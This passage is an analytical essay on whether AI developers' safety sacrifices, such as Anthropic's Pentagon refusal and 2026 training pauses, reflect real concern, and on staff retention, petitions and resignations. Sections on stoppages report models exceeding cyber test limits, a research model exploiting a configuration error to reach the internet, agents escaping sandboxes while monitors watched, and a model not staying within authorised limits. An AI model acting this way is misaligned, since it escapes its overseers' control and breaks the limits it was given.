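The contract was a small part of the expected cost. Anthropic had put its annualised revenue at about $14 billion that month, so even the full $200 million was less than 2% of a year's sales. The designation was a much bigger threat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that companies working with the military end all commercial activity with Anthropic, so it might have lost major customers and suppliers.

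The losses so far have been narrower than that. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, pointed out that neither of the laws available to Hegseth authorised such a broad demand. Congress wrote both to address foreign threats such as the Chinese company Huawei. Several defence contractors nevertheless began switching to other AI providers before any court had ruled. The Pentagon has also been removing Claude from its systems, and a federal court ruling allows it to forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The rest of the federal government may still use Anthropic's products under that ruling.

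Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

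On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

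The case shows that a signal of caution can reach more than one audience. Anthropic accepted a loss to keep its power to make Claude refuse certain tasks. A customer who fears misuse may trust the company more as a result, but the Pentagon saw the same power as a reason to trust it less. A developer that makes its caution credible to one group of outsiders may lose business with another, because it cannot always choose who sees the signal.

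Hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. He said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later. It had accepted that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, relying on existing law and its own technical safeguards to prevent abuse, whereas Anthropic had wanted firmer limits in the contract. The two companies may have disagreed mainly about what guarantee they would accept, rather than which uses they opposed.

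In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, the blogger andreisavine accuses Anthropic of holding to its principles only where its reputation depends on them. The company had just dropped its pledge to pause training, arguing that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. By the same reasoning, the blogger argues, Anthropic should have taken the Pentagon contract, since a competitor was going to take it anyway.

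The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not establish the company's motive. A person can refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, even knowing that somebody else will do it, and still decide that giving up a whole line of research would achieve nothing. If Anthropic mainly wanted to improve its reputation, it took a strange risk. It could not know in February whether the courts would limit Hegseth's demand, and the worst outcome would have cost it far more than the contract.

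Defence contractors moved away from Claude, while its app rose to the top of Apple's US chart for free downloads. The ranking shows a burst of public interest but is poor evidence of lasting sales. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly later in the year, but businesses were also buying more of its coding tools then, so the refusal did not necessarily cause the growth.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Google still signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon "amid employee opposition", in the words of a headline in The Information. Its leaders valued the deal more than any loyalty they wanted from staff.

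Anthropic's refusal fits the signalling explanation well because it was public, expensive and difficult to fake. The other two explanations fit just as well, since staff could admire the decision and leaders could believe in it. Even when outsiders can verify what a company did, they still have to infer why.

### Stopping after something goes wrong

Most of the stoppages in 2026 followed security incidents or failures in internal use. The earliest was OpenAI's suspension of the unreleased model for long tasks. OpenAI disclosed the suspension in July, after it had restored limited access. During the suspension, it lost whatever work its staff could have done with the model. Those staff noticed at once, but outsiders had not known that the model existed, so OpenAI could not have received public credit for the suspension while it lasted. A wish to fix the fault explains the decision well enough.

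Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations on 23 July, after models had gone beyond the limits of such tests. It also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company disclosed the halt on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Staff who ran the evaluations would have known about it for the whole 39 days. Anthropic had disclosed the incidents, which were embarrassing, on 30 July, a month before it disclosed the halt, which reflected well on the company. A developer concerned mainly with its image would have been more likely to announce both together.

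OpenAI was quicker to tell the public about its August pause. It announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, while its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, so outsiders knew about part of the stoppage while it was still delaying the company's work. Because the July breach was already public, OpenAI also had a strong reason to show that it was responding.

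On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed that the company had delayed one of its Muse models, citing safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay helped his case, because common rules seem less necessary if companies already hold back voluntarily. Meta may have had good safety reasons for the delay, but a developer can also postpone a model that is not good enough to sell, and only people inside Meta could tell which had happened.

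OpenAI's next stoppage came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet. On 20 September the company halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools, and said so publicly by 25 September. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research environments.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said that agents could not trivially exploit any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the faults, informed the software's maintainers and resumed training on 1 October, after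 an 11-day pause. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had barred internet access.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so anyone who relied on its public statements could have thought the pause had lasted 33 days, three times its real length. That impression would suit a company that wanted credit for restraint. OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason to wait, since people who find software vulnerabilities commonly let the makers fix them before describing them in public. But it could have announced the restart without the technical details.

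Such a pause can make sense for a company that cares only about its own losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day without training costs $10 million and another serious breach would cost $1 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and further stoppages. If the repairs reduce the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%, they save $150 million on average. An 11-day pause would cost $110 million, less than the repairs save, and the company would break even at 15 days. A 30-day pause for the same repairs would suggest that the company was also counting harm to other people.

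Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures, so the 11-day pause is consistent with both damage control and wider concern. The search for further vulnerabilities is slightly better evidence of wider concern, because a company interested only in appearances might have corrected the one configuration error and carried on. But the July breach had already shown how badly an undiscovered weakness could hurt OpenAI, so even a selfish company had a reason to look for more.

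OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales, and the testers and leaders involved knew the reason before the press reported it. As with Claude in 2022, and unlike in the training pauses, the company held the model back before the public could use it. But business customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident that autumn would have been especially damaging. By December an outside tracker was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption to OpenAI's product line was probably short.

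### When outsiders found out

| Decision | When the company decided | When outsiders learned of it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | 8 March 2023 | Roughly half a year or more |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | February 2026 | February 2026 | Days at most |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Short, if any |
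| OpenAI suspends an internal model | Before its July 2026 disclosure | July 2026, after restoring limited access | Unknown |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations | 23 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 39 days |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Summer 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Probably weeks |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Before 15 September 2026 | 15 September 2026 | Unknown |
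| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | Five days at most |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026, through the press | Unknown |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 22 days |

The two decisions that outsiders heard about fastest both involved people outside the company. The Pentagon was a party to the contract dispute, and customers could see that they had no access to Mythos, so Anthropic could not have kept either decision secret for long. When a company stopped something internal, it could choose when to disclose it and often waited to do so.

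Waiting to disclose a decision weakens the signalling explanation but does not refute it, because the company may expect the decision to become known anyway. By the summer of 2026, developers had good reason to expect that a major stoppage would become public. Hundreds of employees might know about it, outside evaluators had started working inside OpenAI, and California required reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic had far less reason to expect this in 2022, when it had 50 employees and no such reporting duty, so its delay of the first Claude is the hardest of these cases to explain as a signal to the public.

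The table can include only decisions that became public. A stoppage that a company never disclosed would be stronger evidence against signalling than any decision in the table, but outsiders cannot count such cases. They also seldom hear when someone inside a developer proposed a pause and its leaders decided to carry on.

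## Hiring, staying, protesting and leaving

Employees sometimes know that their leaders considered and rejected a pause, even if outsiders never hear of it. If costly safety practices unite the people inside a developer, we would expect people who care about safety to prefer working where leaders carry out those practices. We would also expect some of them to protest or leave when leaders abandon the practices.

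### Who stays and who moves

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees of four companies were still there two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that the Anthropic employees in the sample had joined between 2021 and early 2023.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information it compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, and compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost.

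| Developer | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

Anthropic comes first on every measure, but its retention is only two points above DeepMind's. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees in spring 2022, so SignalFire's sample must have been small. If the sample contained 150 people, chance alone could have moved the retention figure by about six points either way. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to explain by chance. When SignalFire published more data that August, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned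 that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too young for their retention to be judged reliably.

Fast growth inflates the ratio of hires to departures. A company that loses 10% of its staff in a year hires three people for each one who leaves if it grows by 20%, and 16 if it grows by 150%. Applying the same arithmetic to Zeki's figures suggests that Anthropic loses about 7% of its researchers and engineers a year and OpenAI about 21%. This comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and many of Anthropic's staff have had little time to leave. But growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two companies' ratios.

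SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to one. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. It credited Anthropic's success to the freedom it gives researchers, flexible work, clear career paths and a product engineers like, but didn't mention safety.

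Recent departures from DeepMind are better evidence that a change in a company's purpose can drive people away. Current and former staff told Nolan that colleagues had left for money, for shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, and because morale was falling. Some also disliked DeepMind's move from open-ended science to commercial products, and Zeki's researchers think that stricter rules on publishing research made the company less attractive. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". These people cared about something other than pay, as the bonding explanation requires, but it was scientific freedom rather than safety.

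### Money, mission and the founders' pledge

In 2025 Meta offered enormous sums to individual researchers at other companies. OODA Loop reports that Dario Amodei refused to match those offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that he said employees were staying anyway. According to a headline that Fortune ran beside Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. He expects a rival that hears the same reason five times to get "really sick of it". If that works, recruits pressure other developers as well as choosing between them. But both accounts come from Amodei, who heads a company competing for the same people.

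An employee who turned Meta down may also have made a good investment. According to Fortune (2026), investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and by January 2026 it was reportedly discussing a valuation of $350 billion. Shares worth $10 million at the first valuation would be worth about $19 million at the second, if Anthropic issued no new ones. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, a process called vesting, and employees who leave early give up the shares that haven't vested. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' share options vest sooner.

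Some applicants plainly care about money. Fortune (2026) reports that candidates have paid more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through Anthropic's interviews, and that the company worries about money coming before its mission. Burbano's field experiments measured how much pay workers would give up to work for a responsible employer, but nobody has published a comparable figure for AI researchers.

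The founders have tried to show that money is not their motive. Amodei wrote in an essay of 26 January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, so they would give away nearly $21 billion in total and keep about $740 million each.

The founders' pledge to donate most of their wealth could work as a credibility-enhancing display, because a founder who mainly wanted money would find it hard to keep. But it is only a promise until they hand over the money. Staff can also learn little about safety from it, because a founder who donates most of a fortune still has the influence of running a leading developer, and will have more to donate if the company grows faster.

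Other Anthropic employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match their gifts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where the money goes. Matching screens for generosity, whether or not Anthropic intended it to, because it is worth a lot to generous employees and nothing to people who plan to keep everything. But generous people don't necessarily worry much about AI.

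### OpenAI's staff take sides

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft if the board refused.

The employees were unusually united, but not clearly by concern for safety. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving details, so most signatories couldn't judge the charge. But they could estimate how much money they would lose if the company collapsed, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loyalty to colleagues and to Altman must have mattered too. Whatever their reasons, they used their power against the directors whose job was to restrain the company.

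The departures of 2024 fit the bonding explanation better. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers knew that they weren't getting the promised chips while outsiders still believed the pledge. When Jan Leike resigned that May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic within weeks. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune that about half of the company's roughly 30 researchers on the safety of very advanced AI had gone. His count is one critic's estimate, but ordinary turnover would not produce a loss of that size. SignalFire's retention figure implies that only about five of 30 would leave in an ordinary year.

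Some people who care about safety leave the developer that talks about it most. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines, a start-up co-founded by Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Weng left the start-up in the summer of 2026, and that The Information then said she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.

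### Speaking out and staying silent

Leike's resignation alerted the public to a problem, which his former colleagues explained to Fortune. The researchers had joined to do a particular kind of work, and when the company failed to support it, they noticed and some of them said so, which left outsiders better informed. A developer that expects its staff to react like this has more reason to keep promises that outsiders can't check.

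Contracts can stop former employees from criticising a company publicly. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal made his later criticism more credible, since someone with a minor grievance would have been unlikely to risk so much money. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released most former employees from the terms.

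In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a public exchange with the blogger Oliver Habryka that the company's standard severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise it. Anthropic said it had never tied these terms to shares that employees had earned. McCandlish said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

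In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. The Hill counts 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, by Robins-Early in The Guardian, reports that eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to inform governments. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of little use because they cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers were not yet illegal.

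The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Until such a process existed, they wanted employees to be free to go public. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. A hotline run by the company can help correct a fault, but outsiders don't learn about the fault from it.

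Suppose 30 employees know a safety claim is false, and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider within a year. The chance that at least one tells is about 45%. If confidentiality terms cut each person's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to about 14%. In the earlier example of a developer that could fake a practice, even a committed developer did better by faking if the chance of detection was below 37%. Confidentiality terms alone could therefore make faking the better option for such a developer. They also make silence hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether employees are content or are keeping quiet because of the terms.

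Strong attachment can also discourage disclosure. Employees attached to the mission have a reason to expose a lapse, but those attached to their colleagues or the company may prefer to protect them.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several developers published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support tools for slowing down later and does not call on any company to slow down now.

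*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved that day, with 1,134 signatories, 62 of them from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026).

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
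| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The share of staff who signed is about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, as one would expect if Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. But Amodei and several co-founders had signed, so Anthropic's staff had little to fear from joining them. Google's share is overstated because some of its signatories work outside DeepMind.

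Signing carried little risk at OpenAI too. Both companies endorsed the petition, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it was hardly a protest against employers. Even so, 267 people on the saved list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The petition also followed a widely reported incident, so it does not show staff reacting to something only they could see.

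Some of the 70 published comments were blunter than the petition. A Google employee worried that his company was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race, and an Anthropic engineer had seen the pace of AI put pressure on developers "to cut corners on safety". Outsiders can learn something about morale from these remarks, but they cannot identify a safeguard that a company neglected.

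The Decoder points out that the signatories also disagreed. One OpenAI researcher feared every future without a near-term negotiated slowdown. A colleague in robotics thought the United States should not slow down while its competitors advanced. An operations manager at Anthropic, which is trying to build machines smarter than humans, called building them without international controls "insane and suicidal".

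People who feel strongly about safety can disagree bitterly about what it requires, so a shared mission can split a company. Anthropic came out of such a split at OpenAI, although, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, its founders had also quarrelled with colleagues over power and credit. A developer that recruits people for their convictions should expect some of them to leave when it compromises.

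### Resignations in 2026

Two researchers left Anthropic that year with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team working on safeguards, resigned in February and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. He may have known the change was coming, but his letter gave no example that an outsider could check, so the timing is only weak evidence of a connection.

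Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving them up makes his warning more believable, as Kokotajlo's refusal did for his. But Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents over the summer, so outsiders can't tell whether Coxon was reacting to those incidents, to something hidden, or to the direction of the industry.

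Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, publicly made a specific criticism of the company's terms for evaluators. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him, other employees who know about a weak safeguard may conclude that speaking up is risky.

The missing chips at OpenAI are the only clear case in which staff left over a lapse that outsiders could not see. No one is known to have resigned over the lapses in keeping chains of thought away from graders. Those lapses were accidents that engineers had not noticed, so nobody could have left over them at the time.

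### Staff who believe and companies that carry on

Some critics argue that a developer can win its staff's loyalty without letting safety restrain it. In their account, safety teams do real research, most employees mean well, and the leaders may be sincere too. The company follows its policies as long as they don't get in the way of building more powerful models. When they do, the company rewrites the policy or withholds resources from the safety project, and employees find reasons to accept the change. Those who can't accept it leave or lose their jobs.

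Staff could be persuaded in this way by projects that look expensive but are cheap for the company. A safety budget of $50 million would seem enormous to the 40 people spending it, but for a developer that spends $5 billion a year, it is only 1% of costs. Such a budget is a poor credibility-enhancing display, because almost any leader would pay 1% to keep good researchers, even one who cared little about safety.

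OpenAI's undelivered chips and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge both fit this account. A month before Anthropic withdrew the pledge, Wong's Atlantic article *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (2026) described the company as one that warns about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down".

One defence of safety teams is that they can do a great deal of useful work if they leave the release date alone. The people building the next model may grumble about losing 5% of the computing power, but they mind a delayed release much more. The chance to do that work is a good reason for a worried researcher to take the job. But anyone who makes this defence also grants the critics' main point, that staff may be satisfied with arrangements that never delay a model.

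The critics go too far if they claim that safety always gives way. Anthropic held back its first chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, and even employees of rival companies supported that decision. The critics can reply that these decisions also protected the companies' reputations or prevented further losses. But if they explain every sacrifice this way, no sacrifice could prove them wrong. A fairer test would be a delay that staff demanded, leaders resisted and customers never noticed, but no such case has become public.

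If the critics are even partly right, high retention is a poor measure of how much a company values safety. Suppose 14 of 30 safety researchers resign over a broken promise. The 16 who remain are probably more willing to tolerate another broken promise, so the company may keep nearly all of them the following year.

### How much insiders can see

In 2022 nearly everyone at Anthropic must have known about the chatbot the company was holding back. By July 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,500 employees on LinkedIn. If 50 of them know whether a particular safeguard works, an employee who regularly talks to 20 randomly chosen colleagues has only about a one-in-six chance of talking to someone who knows. Most staff would have to rely on the company's announcements, much as outsiders do.

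Growth also reduces the share of staff who were present for past sacrifices. When a research staff grows by 152% in a year, at least six in ten of its members are newcomers, who know about the 2022 delay only from the company's own account.

Employees can still learn more than the public about a company's safety practices. Those who care about safety are likely to know someone on the safety team, and employees can ask questions in internal meetings and find out why a respected colleague resigned. A few trusted specialists could therefore keep a large workforce informed, provided that they stay and the company lets them speak. So even a few departures from a safety team can matter a great deal, because the remaining staff lose their best source of information.

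### The evidence that is missing

The bonding explanation needs evidence of what staff thought before and after their company made or abandoned a sacrifice, but no developer has published a survey that shows this. Figures on departures by team would also help, because a broken safety promise should drive away more safety researchers than sales staff. Records of the job offers that recruits turned down, including pay and shares, would show whether anyone gives up money to work for a more careful developer.

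Even good records would leave some events hard to interpret. Within a few days in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and refused the Pentagon's terms. Level resignations that spring could have meant that staff were indifferent to both decisions, or that pride in the refusal offset disappointment over the dropped promise. Surveying employees about each decision separately could distinguish these explanations, but only if someone had also surveyed the same employees in January.
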